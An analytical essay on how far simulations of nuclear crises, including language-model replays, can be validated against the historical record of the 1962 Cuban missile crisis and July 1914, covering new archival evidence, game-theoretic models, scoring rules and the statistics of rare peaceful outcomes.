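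American warships had been dropping small explosive charges to make the Soviet submarine B-59 surface, and it came up that night with its batteries exhausted. The Americans did not know that its captain, Valentin Savitsky, had a nuclear torpedo. He could have dived and fought, but he stayed on the surface and signaled. Neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev took part in the decision.

On the evening of 27 October Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. He offered a promise not to invade Cuba, said secretly that the Jupiter missiles would leave Turkey within four or five months, and asked for an answer within a day. Khrushchev could hold out, insist on a public trade or accept. On 28 October Soviet radio broadcast his agreement to dismantle the missiles in Cuba.

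### Why researchers favour this crisis

Few other confrontations have a record so convenient for testing simulations. Kennedy secretly taped the ExComm meetings, and McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, later transcribed the tapes of 27 October (Bundy and Blight 1987). A modeller can give a simulated Kennedy the intelligence from a particular morning and compare its choice with what the real Kennedy said that afternoon. The crisis also seems to have had only two decision-makers and a known end date.

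The tapes cover only the American side. The Soviet equivalent is a few pages of notes that reduce whole debates to fragments, so a modeller can check a simulated Kennedy's reasoning far more closely than a simulated Khrushchev's. Dixit and colleagues also argue that the crisis was not a two-person game, because each leader headed a coalition of people with different aims and information, whom he did not fully control.

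The end date is also a matter of choice. On 28 October Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles, but the two sides argued about Soviet bombers in Cuba until 20 November, when Kennedy lifted the blockade. The National Security Archive's *Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60* (2022) counts 59 days, from the arrival of the first warheads on 4 October to the departure of the last on 1 December. During November Soviet leaders intended to leave tactical nuclear weapons on the island and train Cubans to use them, but changed their minds because they could not control their ally. A simulation that stops on 28 October omits this second negotiation, in which Fidel Castro, the Cuban leader, was a main participant.

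### The letters and the ships

The first accounts came mostly from Kennedy's circle and described a firm president who made an aggressor back down. Tapes, conferences of former participants and Soviet documents have since undermined much of that picture. The Cold War International History Project (2024) singles out the Presidium notes and Khrushchev's explanation of his motives to the Czechoslovak leader Antonín Novotný on 30 October.

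In 1962 ExComm believed that Khrushchev had written the first letter alone and that hard-liners had forced the second on him. The notes in Wilson Center's *Presidium Protocol 62* (1962) show Khrushchev dictating the second letter himself. He also considered asking for the removal of American bases in Pakistan. A simulation in which the Presidium overruled Khrushchev on 27 October would have matched ExComm's account, but the notes show it would have been wrong.

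The account of the Soviet ships has also been revised. The Presidium recalled most of them on 23 October, before the blockade was in force. In the popular version, they turned back when they came up against the American navy, and the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume XI* still describes a tense approach to the blockade line before ships began to turn round on the afternoon of 24 October. A simulated Khrushchev who sent the missile ships on until they met a destroyer would once have scored well, but one who recalled them as soon as he had read Kennedy's speech would score better today.

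### The missiles in Turkey

The published settlement left out the Jupiter promise, and Robert Kennedy crossed it out of his report of the meeting with Dobrynin. Khrushchev tried to confirm the arrangement in a private letter, quoted in the National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis Cover-Up*, but Robert Kennedy refused to accept the letter. The State Department then told its embassies in Ankara and Rome to avoid any "fallacious comparison" between the two withdrawals, according to the National Security Archive. President Kennedy's advisers did not fully acknowledge the deal until 1989, after Dobrynin disclosed it.

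Until then, a simulated Kennedy who refused any trade and prevailed through an ultimatum would have looked accurate, and one who secretly offered to remove the Jupiters would have looked weak and unhistorical. Those judgments would now be reversed. The National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis @60* (2022) reports that Pentagon staff reviewed the crisis without knowing about the trade and drew the wrong conclusions.

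### Soviet weapons and troops on the island

In 1992 General Anatoly Gribkov, who had helped plan the Soviet deployment, stunned McNamara by telling a conference in Havana that tactical nuclear weapons had been in Cuba during the crisis. The National Security Archive (2013) counts 98 such warheads: 80 for cruise missiles, 12 for short-range Luna rockets and 6 bombs. Morgan counts 104 because he adds six for coastal defence missiles. American intelligence never detected any of the warheads. It had photographed a Luna launcher, and on 26 October the CIA director told Kennedy that such weapons could carry nuclear warheads, but nobody followed this up.

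The discovery changes how a control team should rule on an American invasion. Before 1992, the team could reasonably have treated the landing as a conventional battle. Now it would have to consider the cruise missiles that Soviet troops had placed near the American naval base at Guantánamo, and how the United States would probably respond if the troops fired them.

The record is less clear on whether local commanders could have fired nuclear weapons without Moscow's permission. Gribkov said that Malinovsky had authorised it orally in case of a landing, but the written order is an unsigned draft. On 27 October Malinovsky (1962), in *Telegram from TROSTNIK to PAVLOV*, "categorically" forbade the commander in Cuba to use nuclear weapons without orders from Moscow. If a Soviet commander in a simulation fired on his own initiative, his action would be impossible under the old account, almost expected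 under Gribkov's, and disobedient under the telegram. Disobedience was possible, since the officers who shot down the U-2 had acted against Moscow's wishes. The National Security Archive still thinks that a landing would very probably have met nuclear fire, but no event can confirm this because the Americans never landed.

Washington also badly underestimated the number of Soviet troops in Cuba. The American Scholar's *Seconds from Midnight*, a review of a history by Serhii Plokhy, puts the CIA's estimate at 4,000, when there were almost 43,000. A simulated general who promised a quick victory would sound sensible if there were 4,000 troops but reckless if there were 43,000. If scenario writers give a simulated Kennedy the true figure and it rejects an invasion because of it, it will match the real Kennedy's choice for a reason he could not have had. The players therefore need the CIA's estimate,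 while the control team needs the true figure.

### What happened on B-59

The story of the Soviet submarine B-59 has changed more often than any other part of the record. The commanders' report of December 1962 did not mention an incident on board. A Russian journalist published the story in 1995, based on interviews with Vadim Orlov, who headed the submarine's radio intercept unit. In the version that spread after a Havana conference in 2002, three officers had to agree before firing the nuclear torpedo, and one of them, Vasily Arkhipov, refused.

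The National Security Archive (2022) published Arkhipov's only known public account, from 1997. He described American planes firing past the submarine and blinding the captain with searchlights. He said that a captain in that position could have ordered a dive and then used his weapons. But he did not say that Savitsky tried to do this, did not mention his own role, and used the word "nuclear" only when quoting a headline. Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the submarines, said in 2012 that Savitsky did call for the nuclear torpedo. According to Ketov, a signalman with his equipment was blocking the ladder, Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling and called Savitsky back, and the order never reached the torpedo officer.

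Neither Orlov nor Ketov witnessed the exchange on the tower. American ships' logs confirm the charges and the surfacing, but not what the captain said. Before 1995, a simulation in which the captain moved to use a nuclear torpedo would have seemed far-fetched. After 2002, one in which three officers voted on it would have seemed correct, but Ketov's account contains no vote. If he was right, the outcome depended partly on a blocked ladder, which a simulation could include only as a random event.

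### Documents released since 2022

In May 2022 the Russian defence ministry declassified papers on the operation. The Wilson Center's *Blundering on the Brink* introduces English translations of more than 30 of them, including a report to Khrushchev on the U-2 and complaints that the tropical climate was ruining equipment.

Radchenko and Zubok used these and other newly released papers in *Blundering on the brink*, which describes the deployment as a badly planned gamble. The commander of the Soviet missile forces, who knew little about missiles, had told Khrushchev that Cuba's palm trees would hide them. In July, officers inspected the sites and found the trees 40 to 50 feet apart, covering one-sixteenth of the ground. They told their superiors, but the news apparently never reached Khrushchev.

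Khrushchev's reliance on a false report affects any simulation that begins before the missiles arrive. A simulated Khrushchev who weighed accurate reports and took a calculated risk would have fit the older picture of a bold strategist. That simulation now looks wrong, even though its choice matches, because the real Khrushchev was misinformed. A simulated Khrushchev who received the officers' warning and cancelled the plan would make a different choice from the real one, but the fault might lie in the briefing. A commander's report published in 2013 had already criticised the camouflage, so the finding is not entirely new. The new papers mainly explain how the mistake happened.

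### Why did Khrushchev withdraw?

Historians disagree about why Khrushchev withdrew the missiles. One explanation is that he had to give way because the United States had nuclear superiority, with far more weapons that could reach its opponent. Daniel Ellsberg, then a junior analyst on one of the crisis working groups, accepted this reasoning at the time and put the chance of war between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. He later decided that senior officials' much higher estimates had been right. Others credit American conventional strength in the Caribbean, which let the United States blockade Cuba without attacking it, a view the National Security Archive summarises. Still others stress the bargain over Cuba and Turkey, or both leaders' fear that they were losing control.

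The Presidium notes help to date Khrushchev's change of mind. Wilson Center's *Presidium Protocol No. 61* (1962) shows him already proposing on 25 October to dismantle the missiles in exchange for a guarantee that the United States would not attack Cuba. This was two days before the loss of the U-2 and the secret offer on Turkey, so neither can explain why he was willing to withdraw. He told his colleagues that if the Soviet Union fired, the Americans would fire too, which is consistent with either kind of American superiority.

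On 27 October Khrushchev thought an American attack unlikely and increased his demands. That fits an explanation based on threats, since he asked for more when the threat seemed weaker. It also fits one based on bargaining, because he had just read a column by the American journalist Walter Lippmann that suggested trading the American missiles in Turkey for the Soviet missiles in Cuba.

Khrushchev then settled within a day, for reasons that are uncertain. The loss of Anderson's plane may have influenced him, since it went down after Soviet radio was due to broadcast the second letter. Castro, expecting an invasion, had also sent a message that Khrushchev understood as a call to strike first with nuclear weapons. Khrushchev later wrote to his ambassador in Havana that the telegram about this message had played a part in his decision. That may be true, but the ambassador had to defend the withdrawal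 to Castro, so it was also a convenient thing to tell him.

Dixit and colleagues, following earlier historians, think that Khrushchev decided to back down before Dobrynin's message about Robert Kennedy's offer on Turkey reached him. The notes in Wilson Center's *Presidium Protocol 63* (1962) fit that order, because the agreement to dismantle the missiles comes near the beginning of the session and Dobrynin's report comes later. If so, the offer made backing down more attractive but did not prompt the decision. But the notes don't record when anyone in the room first heard of the offer, so the order remains uncertain.

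### The crisis as a game of chicken

Dixit and colleagues try to explain the withdrawal by modelling the crisis as a thirteen-step game of chicken between two leaders, with one step for each day from 16 to 28 October. Each day, both leaders simultaneously choose whether to concede or hold out. If only one concedes, he loses 1 point and the other gains 1. If both concede, neither gains or loses. If neither concedes, either disaster strikes, with a probability that rises each day, or the game continues. Each leader knows how many points he would lose in a disaster, a number *C* between 0 and 10, but not how many the other would lose.

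In the model, disaster is certain on the last day unless one leader concedes. If a leader thinks his opponent will concede with probability *q*, his expected payoff is −(1 − *q*) from conceding and *q* − (1 − *q*)*C* from holding out, where *C* is his loss if neither concedes. He should therefore concede if *C* is greater than 1/(1 − *q*), which is 1.25 if he gives his opponent a 20 per cent chance of conceding. Leaders who fear war most concede early, so each day without a concession is evidence that both are tougher than they seemed. A leader whose *C* is below 1 never concedes, and the model assumes that one leader in ten is of this type.

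With these inputs, the estimated risk of disaster is near 50 per cent for Saturday 27 October and near 60 per cent cumulatively. The daily probabilities are guesses. Dixit and colleagues started them at 1 per cent, matched the middle days to Kennedy's reported estimate of 20 per cent or more, and raised them sharply for the last two days. The risk estimates therefore largely reflect these inputs, although the researchers found that the estimates changed little when they varied the maximum cost of disaster from 5 to 20. They call the numbers rough indicators.

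The 60 per cent also applies only if neither side gives way for twelve days, so it is not the chance of war that a forecaster should have given on 16 October. Standoffs that long are rare in the model. A leader who conceded on 22 October would have a *C* of about 4.3, so both leaders would still be holding out after that day in fewer than one crisis in five (0.43 squared is 0.18).

The model also departs from the record. Khrushchev did not know until 22 October that Kennedy had found the missiles, so he could hardly have conceded in the first six steps. Because a single concession makes one side the winner and the other the loser, the model cannot represent a settlement in which Khrushchev withdrew his missiles and Kennedy secretly gave up the Jupiters.

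Some of the history behind the model is also out of date. Dixit and colleagues write that the Soviet Union had never before placed nuclear missiles abroad, but Morgan notes that it placed some in East Germany in 1959. They also write that American surveillance discovered tactical nuclear weapons in Cuba on 26 October, but it had found only launchers that could fire them. These errors do not affect the mathematics, but they show how easily outdated history can get into a model built in 2023.

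### What a simulation can be marked on

To help researchers compare many crises, the ICB data reduce the episode to a single crisis from 16 October to 20 November, with the United States, the Soviet Union and Cuba as the actors. Coders give each crisis one of four levels of violence, from none to full-scale war, and give each state an outcome such as victory, compromise or defeat. The violence scale covers only fighting that took place, so it doesn't measure how close B-59 came to firing. A coder who read only the published letters might record an American victory, while one who included the Jupiters in the settlement could defend recording a compromise.

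A replay can be marked in more detail, but not equally well at every point:

| Decision | Firm enough to mark | Still uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Kennedy keeps the secret for six days | What he would have done with an earlier discovery |
| Blockade or air strike | Blockade first, with a strike in reserve | Which argument persuaded him |
| Moscow's first response | Most ships recalled, warheads sent on to port | Whether Khrushchev would have approved tactical nuclear use |
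| Two letters | Khrushchev raises his price; Kennedy answers the first letter | How far Lippmann's column influenced him |
| The lost U-2 | Officers in Cuba fire without Moscow's approval; Kennedy does not retaliate that day | What he would have done after a second loss |
| B-59 | The submarine surfaces and does not fire | Whether Savitsky ordered the torpedo |
| Settlement | Withdrawal for a no-invasion pledge and the Jupiters | Which part of the offer, if any, was decisive |

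The middle column lists choices supported by documents from the time or by several independent witnesses. Most of the right-hand column concerns motives, or events that did not happen. A scorer can check whether a simulated American leader's reasons resemble those on the American tapes, but there is often too little evidence of Soviet reasoning to make the same comparison.

The largest gap in the record is what would have happened if Khrushchev had refused on 28 October. Morgan believes Kennedy would have ordered air strikes and an invasion within a day or two, and Dixit and colleagues make the same assumption in their model's last step, where disaster is certain. But Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, recalled in his memoirs that Kennedy had approved a fallback plan for the United Nations to propose the missile trade. So if Khrushchev refuses in a simulation, there is evidence for both a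 Kennedy who invades and one who turns to the UN, and scorers have no real event to show which is more accurate.

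## What can a crisis that ended peacefully prove about a simulation?

Theodore Sorensen, President Kennedy's speechwriter, reported that Kennedy put the odds of war in October 1962 at "somewhere between one out of three and even". If Kennedy was right, an accurate simulation run many times from the same point in the crisis should end in war a third to half of the time. A simulation that always ended in peace would then be wrong, but comparing it with history would not reveal the error, because the crisis happened only once and ended peacefully.

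### Where Kennedy's odds come from

Hellman's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* traces Kennedy's estimate to a single page of Sorensen's 1965 book *Kennedy*. Kennedy made the estimate after the crisis, and Sorensen, a loyal aide, published it after Kennedy's death. Sorensen was not always a reliable witness. Bernstein's *Reconsidering the Perilous Cuban Missile Crisis 50 Years Later* calls the book's account of the crisis uncritical, and Sorensen later admitted cutting references to the trade over Turkey from Robert Kennedy's posthumous memoir.

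The figure has also changed in the retelling. Sorensen wrote of war, but a 1997 essay from the National Security Archive gives one in three as Kennedy's odds of nuclear war, and the Harvard Gazette (2007) attributes the whole range to historians. The difference between war and nuclear war matters because Kennedy's advisers were estimating the chance of nuclear war. McGeorge Bundy put the chance of a nuclear exchange at 1 in 100, and Douglas Dillon, the Treasury secretary, saw no real risk of one. A 40 per cent chance of war is consistent with a 1 per cent chance of nuclear war if a war would have had a 1 in 40 chance of turning nuclear.

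A simulation does not have to match Kennedy's figure either. Part of that figure reflected his uncertainty about Khrushchev, who by 25 October was already proposing to withdraw the missiles in exchange for a guarantee about Cuba. A simulation that modeled Khrushchev accurately might rightly end in peace more often than Kennedy expected. But Kennedy also did not know of dangers that would have raised his estimate, such as the nuclear torpedo on B-59. The paradox holds despite these doubts, because it requires only that there was some real chance of war.

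### What one peaceful ending is worth

Suppose simulation A ends in peace in 90 per cent of its runs and simulation B in 60 per cent. After a peaceful crisis, a researcher can compare them by dividing their probabilities of peace, 0.9 by 0.6, so the evidence favours A by 1.5 to 1. Someone who had thought both equally likely to be the better model would now give A a 60 per cent chance.

If simulation A gives each crisis a 10 per cent chance of ending in war and simulation B gives it 40 per cent, a peaceful ending favours A by 1.5 to 1. A war favours B by 4 to 1, which cancels more than three peaceful endings. When the crises are independent, the researcher can multiply these ratios. It takes eight peaceful endings in a row, which favour A by 26 to 1, to pass 20 to 1, a rough standard for strong evidence. Even if A is exactly right, eight crises will all end peacefully only 43 per cent of the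 time. On average, a researcher would need about 13 crises to reach 20 to 1 in favour of a perfectly accurate A.

The peaceful outcome of October 1962 slightly favours a simulation that always ends in peace over one that gives war a 42 per cent chance, the middle of the range Kennedy estimated. The likelihood ratio is 1.7 to 1. Kennedy would have thought the favoured simulation wrong.

Lundgren (2013), in *What Are the Odds?*, used this kind of reasoning to estimate the risk itself. Lundgren read Kennedy's figure as the chance of nuclear war and started from 21.3 per cent, the midpoint between that figure and Bundy's. The model assumes that nuclear war can only follow a major military provocation, such as an American invasion of Cuba, and that such a provocation leads to nuclear war half the time. Because no such provocation occurred, the estimate for a crisis like the Cuban one falls to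 11.5 per cent. Lundgren also assumes that all the other Cold War crises together carried as much risk as the Cuban one, and their peaceful endings lower the estimate to 7.5 per cent.

One event nearly halved the estimate because Lundgren's starting belief carried only about as much weight as 1.2 observed crises. Other reasonable starting beliefs would change less. If either Kennedy's midpoint or Bundy's figure is exactly right, and each is equally likely, a peaceful ending favours Bundy's figure by 1.7 to 1 and the estimate falls only to 16 per cent. The size of the update depends as much on the researcher's assumptions as on the crisis.

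Hermann, Phillips and Thorson (1973), in *Theories and Forecasting in International Relations*, illustrated the same difficulty with a hypothetical theory that puts the chance of war at 0.75 under certain conditions, which then arise without a war. Only a long series of forecasts could show whether the theory is wrong. They concluded that because wars are too rare to provide such a series, confidence in such a theory has to come partly from evidence other than its forecasts.

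### Thirty crises without nuclear use

Even a few dozen peaceful crises could not rule out a substantial risk of nuclear use. If each of 30 crises comparable to the Cuban one had a probability *p* of nuclear use, the chance that all 30 would end without it is (1 − *p*)³⁰, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is 9.5 per cent. Thirty crises without nuclear use are therefore compatible, at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence, with a risk of nearly one in ten per crisis. This record would fit both a simulation that produces nuclear use in 8 per cent of its runs and one that never produces it.

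Medical researchers meet the same problem when nobody in a drug trial suffers a serious side effect. They use the rule of three, dividing 3 by the number of cases to get an upper limit on the rate, which here is 10 per cent. *Missing data as data* credits the rule to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of such trials to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, and the same question applies to crises.

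Lowering the limit to 1 per cent would take 300 comparable crises. The International Crisis Behavior Project's *Version 16* (2025) lists 512 international crises between 1918 and 2021, but few of them resembled October 1962.

The calculation also assumes that the crises were independent. The International Crisis Behavior Project identifies 39 protracted conflicts, in which the same rivals confront each other repeatedly. If the 30 peaceful crises came from ten rivalries, and every crisis within a rivalry was bound to end the same way, they would amount to ten observations and the upper limit would rise to 26 per cent. Crises within a real rivalry are probably neither fully independent nor bound to end the same way.

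Crises in different parts of the world can also affect each other. The National Security Archive essay suggests that American officials might have had less faith in graduated pressure on Vietnam if they had not believed that Khrushchev simply backed down in 1962. Bernstein wonders whether President Johnson, who did not know about the secret trade, would have negotiated more flexibly if he had known. If these suggestions are right, Cuba and Vietnam are not independent tests of a simulated American government.

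Researchers could not remove one bias however carefully they chose their cases. A general nuclear war would have left few people to document it, so any surviving record of nuclear crises is bound to look peaceful.

### What near misses add

Hellman compares each year from 1955 on to a coin toss in which heads means nuclear war, and counts 66 tails in a row. If the risk were 10 per cent a year, the chance of 66 years without nuclear war would be about one in a thousand. At 1 per cent a year, Hellman's own estimate, it would be 52 per cent, and at 0.1 per cent it would be 94 per cent. Those 66 years therefore give little basis for choosing between the last two estimates, although one risk is ten times the other. Hellman argues that we can learn more by looking at how close the world came to nuclear war, because a near miss like the one in 1962 tells us more than an uneventful year.

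His example is the supersonic airliner Concorde, which had no fatal crash until July 2000. The official inquiry counted 57 tyre failures in the fleet, six of which had punctured a fuel tank. The crash began in the same way. Someone who had studied the partial failures could have seen the danger before anyone was killed.

A researcher could likewise score a simulation on the intermediate steps of a crisis, such as how often an officer fires without permission. Some of the dangerous events of October 1962 were outside either leader's control. Bernstein lists a test launch of an American long-range missile from California, which Soviet observers might have mistaken for an attack, and an American U-2 that strayed into Soviet airspace while fighters with nuclear missiles took off to help it. In a paper for the United States Institute of Peace (USIP, 2008), the journalist Michael Dobbs argues that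 the real danger came more from unforeseen events than from the leaders' deliberations. A replay in which only Kennedy and Khrushchev act would never produce such events, so it could understate the risk even if it simulated both leaders perfectly.

But researchers have to interpret near misses, and their interpretation can determine the result. Hellman suggests a chance of around 25 per cent that the Soviet submarine B-59 would have fired its nuclear torpedo, reasoning that two officers had to agree and each was as likely as not to do so. Ketov's account of a blocked ladder and a misread signal does not support that calculation. In Lundgren's model, the chance that an accident or false alarm would have caused nuclear war during the Cold War is 34.9 per cent. It drops to 14.6 per cent without one incident in 1983, when the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov reported an apparent American missile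 attack as a false alarm. Lundgren counts this as a mistake by the Soviet warning system that Petrov happened to correct. Someone who thought Petrov was simply doing his job would reach a much lower estimate from the same history.

Hellman also proposes using wargames that ended badly to estimate the steps that no real crisis has reached. There may be nothing better to use, but a researcher who did this could not then test wargames against the resulting estimates.

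### How the choice of cases can decide the winner

No confrontation between nuclear powers has led to nuclear use, so a simulation that never escalates would get a perfect score on a test made up only of such confrontations. It would get that score whatever kept it from escalating, even if a programming fault had left it stuck in endless talks.

The Brier score shows how this happens. Suppose that a researcher tests a simulation on four crises, two of which escalated to war, and compares it with the rule "always forecast peace":

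| Crisis | What happened | Simulation's chance of war | Its squared error | Squared error of "always peace" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | War | 0.8 | 0.04 | 1 |
| 2 | War | 0.6 | 0.16 | 1 |
| 3 | Peace | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 4 | Peace | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Average, all four | | | 0.0825 | 0.5 |
| Average, crises 3 and 4 only | | | 0.065 | 0 |

Over all four crises, the simulation scores far better than the "always peace" rule, and better than a constant forecast of 50 per cent, which would score 0.25. On the two peaceful crises alone, "always peace" beats the simulation with a perfect score. A test on the two wars alone would also be misleading, because it would favour a rule that always forecast war.

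A sample with equal numbers of wars and peaceful endings creates a different distortion. Suppose one real crisis in twenty escalates. Over a representative sample, "always peace" scores 0.05, and a forecaster who always says 5 per cent scores 0.0475. If the simulation in the table kept making errors of the same size, it would score about 0.067, worse than both. It can tell a dangerous crisis from a safe one, but it overstates the danger in safe ones. A researcher who uses equal numbers therefore has to give the peaceful cases more weight, in line with their true frequency, before judging whether the simulation's probabilities are right.

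How useful such a simulation is also depends on who uses it. A foreign ministry deciding which of its twenty current disputes to watch might gladly accept extra false alarms in return for advance notice of one war, but a president deciding whether to strike first based on a forecast should not accept them.

Datasets that cover crises both with and without war have existed for decades. Leng (2006), in *Behavioral Correlates of War, 1816-1979*, coded states' moves and responses in 45 crises, some of which involved war. But Adl and Williams compare their language models with governments in territorial superpower disputes from 1945 to 2015. Since the United States and the Soviet Union never fought a full-scale war against each other, that comparison can reveal little about how well the models recognise a crisis that is about to end in such a war.

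### A fair historical test

Nuclear use cannot be the outcome in such a test, so researchers could test whether a simulation predicts war, defined as either of the two highest levels on the ICB data's scale of violence.

They would write down a rule for choosing the crises before seeing any results. The rule might draw at random 30 crises since 1945 that reached those levels and 30 that did not, with at most one from any protracted conflict. The sample might not include October 1962, which would be no loss, since people choose that crisis because it is famous. The rule would also have to cover one-sided crises, in which one government thinks it is in a crisis and its adversary does not. The International Crisis Behavior Project reports that researchers found 109 of these between 1918 and 1994 and that states behaved differently in them. Its website also offers a dataset of "near crises",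 and including some of them would show whether a simulation turns every border incident into a war.

Next, the researchers would identify the decision points. Douglass and Partridge have converted the project's written accounts of crises into ICBe, a dataset of individual events, which could help locate these points without anyone choosing them by hand. At each point, the players would receive only what their government knew on that day, and somebody who does not know the outcome would check the briefing for hints of it. Language models need a further safeguard against hindsight, because their training data includes how the famous crises ended.

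Each simulation would run many times. With 100 runs, the share that ends in war would have a standard error of at most 5 percentage points. More runs would add little, because they would still test the simulation against only one event, the crisis of October 1962.

Researchers would also settle the instructions, rules and scoring in advance, and adjust the simulation using only crises outside the test. Otherwise they could change the wording after seeing the results and make the simulation match almost any history. Elbaum and Panter cut a model's escalation score by more than half with fewer than fifty words.

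A simulation's score means little without something to compare it with. Hermann and colleagues point out that statisticians usually compare forecasts with chance, when the relevant standard may be whatever other method is available. For a crisis simulation, the alternatives are the base rate of escalation and the unaided judgement of people who read the same briefings but play no game. A government should use a two-page summary instead of an expensive simulation if people who read the summary predict at least as well as a hundred runs of the simulation.

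The better a simulation is, the fewer crises are needed to show that it beats guessing. Suppose half the crises in a sample ended in war and half ended peacefully, and a simulation always gives one outcome an 80 per cent chance and is right 80 per cent of the time. It would need about 30 crises for its expected lead on the Brier score, over a forecaster who always says 50 per cent, to reach two standard errors. A simulation that gave 70 per cent and was right 70 per cent of the time would need more than 80. The sample of 60 would therefore be enough to recognise a good simulation but might miss the advantage of a mediocre one.

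### Runs that leave the record

In many runs a simulated leader will do something the real leader did not, and after that there is no historical record to compare the run with. If a simulated Kennedy bombs the missile sites on 20 October, nobody knows how the real Khrushchev would have replied.

One remedy is to return the simulation to the real course of events before each new decision. Every choice then starts from the historical situation, but the researcher never learns how the simulation performs after its own choices have changed that situation. If each run instead continues on its own path, even a good simulation will seldom reproduce history. One that matches the real choice 80 per cent of the time at each of seven decisions will match all seven in only 21 per cent of its runs. Hermann and colleagues cite work on systems with loosely connected parts, which showed that researchers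 can test the parts separately only over short periods, because interactions between them dominate later. Accuracy on separate decisions therefore doesn't guarantee a realistic path from the first threat to the last.

Documents can help us judge a simulation's first departure from what happened. Hellman cites a second version of Kennedy's speech of 22 October, which announces that the Air Force has already attacked the missile sites. A run in which Kennedy chooses the air strike is therefore not absurd, although a draft does not show how close he came to using it. What would have followed is much less certain. After former officials from both sides met in Moscow in January 1989, a Los Angeles Times article (1989) concluded that nobody would ever know whether Khrushchev would have answered an invasion of Cuba with an attack on Berlin.

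Uncertainty also grows with each step of a counterfactual. A historian who is 70 per cent confident in each of four steps should be only 24 per cent confident in the whole sequence. Small changes are easier to study. To examine Morgan's argument about an earlier discovery of the missiles, a researcher could change only the date of the reconnaissance flight and compare the two sets of runs. Any difference would follow from the simulation's assumptions, and no document could confirm it, but historians could inspect the steps that produced it.

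### Can one crisis test the reasoning?

A defender of historical comparisons could reply that the peaceful ending is the least informative thing about the missile crisis. The record also contains hours of argument, a series of choices and an unusual settlement. Lakkaraju and colleagues set out four checks on a model that simulates individual actors: whether its parts resemble the real world, whether its larger processes and patterns do, whether its input data are sound, and whether its results match real results. A single well-documented crisis can help with the first three checks even if it is nearly useless for the fourth.

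The defence has some force, because one crisis can be strong evidence against a simulation that rules out a specific feature of it. Most theories of the crisis allowed for peace, but fewer would have predicted a secret trade. Suppose none of simulation A's 300 runs ends with a secret promise about the missiles in Turkey, while 60 of simulation B's do. By the rule of three, the chance of such an ending is at most about 1 per cent in A, compared with 20 per cent in B. The real settlement then favours B by about 20 to 1, nearly as much as eight peaceful endings did in the earlier comparison. But researchers would have to choose the detail before running the simulations, because every crisis has so many peculiarities that a search afterwards will turn up a few on which any simulation does well.

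Reasons also matter because an event may have had several causes, each sufficient to produce it. Hermann and colleagues call such an event overdetermined and warn that a theory can forecast it correctly while including only one of the causes. Khrushchev's withdrawal may be an example. A simulated Khrushchev who cared only about nuclear superiority would withdraw, and so might one who cared only about Cuba's safety. The two would act differently in a crisis where the United States had the stronger arsenal but offered no guarantee to the weaker side's ally, so telling them apart would require cases other than the Cuban missile crisis.

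Plausibility is a poor guide to whether simulated reasoning is faithful to the real reasoning. Bernstein judges that the ExComm discussions were intellectually poor. The advisers never worked systematically through the possible Soviet motives, and they hardly considered that Khrushchev might be defending Cuba or responding to the American missiles in Turkey. On the first day, Kennedy had apparently forgotten that those missiles were there. The group also passed quickly over secret diplomacy, although Charles Bohlen, a former ambassador to Moscow, urged Kennedy in a letter to try it first. Experts would probably find a simulated meeting more convincing than the real tapes if its advisers weighed all these points, even though the real advisers did not.

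A stricter method would be to list the arguments on the tapes of each meeting, then count how many appear in the simulated meeting and how many new ones it adds. The count needs a control, because talk of resolve, allies and the danger of looking weak would suit almost any crisis. If the simulated discussion of Cuba matched the minutes of a meeting about Berlin as well as it matched the Cuba tapes, the match would be evidence only that the simulation can produce typical crisis talk.

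A simulation that closely matches the events of 1962 could still fail under different conditions. Hermann and colleagues describe a theory of university enrolment that fitted past figures well but, when planners extended it far enough, predicted that the United States would have more students than people. They recommend looking for such failures by pushing a model's inputs beyond their normal range, which requires no historical outcome for comparison. A researcher could tell a simulated Kennedy, who has deliberated sensibly for a week, that a nuclear weapon has destroyed the base at Guantánamo and that he has fifteen minutes to respond. If he asks for more position papers, the simulation has a fault that the researcher could not have found by comparing it with the peaceful record of October 1962.

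## What have simulations that replay 1914 and 1962 shown?

A few researchers have started simulations from the opening of a historical crisis and compared what followed with the record. Most chose October 1962 or July 1914, when a murder in Sarajevo led to a general war within six weeks. A replay that matches history is evidence for the simulation only if it could have gone another way. If a simulated Kennedy is scripted to choose the blockade, his choice doesn't show that the simulation can predict what a president would do. For each replay, then, it matters whether the simulated leaders were free to depart from history and whether the scoring would have detected it if they had.

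### Students in July 1914

In the summer of 1961, students at Northwestern University played the leaders of five great powers of 1914 without being told that the game was based on that year (Hermann and Hermann, 1967, *An Attempt to Simulate the Outbreak of World War I*). The researchers adapted the Inter-Nation Simulation, a game in which people make decisions for imaginary countries and formulas calculate the effects on each country's resources. They gave the players disguised versions of world history, policy statements and the diplomatic messages that governments had sent in 1914. The game had no geography, so the students had to imagine where the countries lay.

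Hermann and Hermann also tried to match the players to the leaders by personality. They chose historical figures who had influence in July 1914, whatever their rank. One was Philippe Berthelot, who ran the French foreign ministry while the president and premier were visiting Russia. Hermann and Hermann coded each man's traits from a small sample of writings. They call the traits tentative approximations, and nobody repeated the coding to check it.

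Afterwards the players completed a questionnaire on how closely the game resembled each of several historical episodes. Most ticked more than one, so Hermann and Hermann could not tell how much more the game had reminded the players of 1914 than of, say, Hitler's ultimatum to Poland. Seeing the list may also have suggested the First World War to some of them. The messengers, who saw more of the game than any player, completed the same questionnaire, and six of the nine reported a likeness to the First World War. One messenger seems to have mentioned the likeness to several players near the end of one run.

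This replay could have failed, because the students were free to act differently from the leaders of 1914. But two runs were too few to settle much, whatever their outcome. If a faithful simulation of July 1914 would produce war half the time, two runs would both end in war a quarter of the time and both in peace a quarter of the time. Hermann and Hermann hesitated to publish such a small study, and they presented it as a trial of a way to evaluate simulations, not as proof that the Inter-Nation Simulation was valid.

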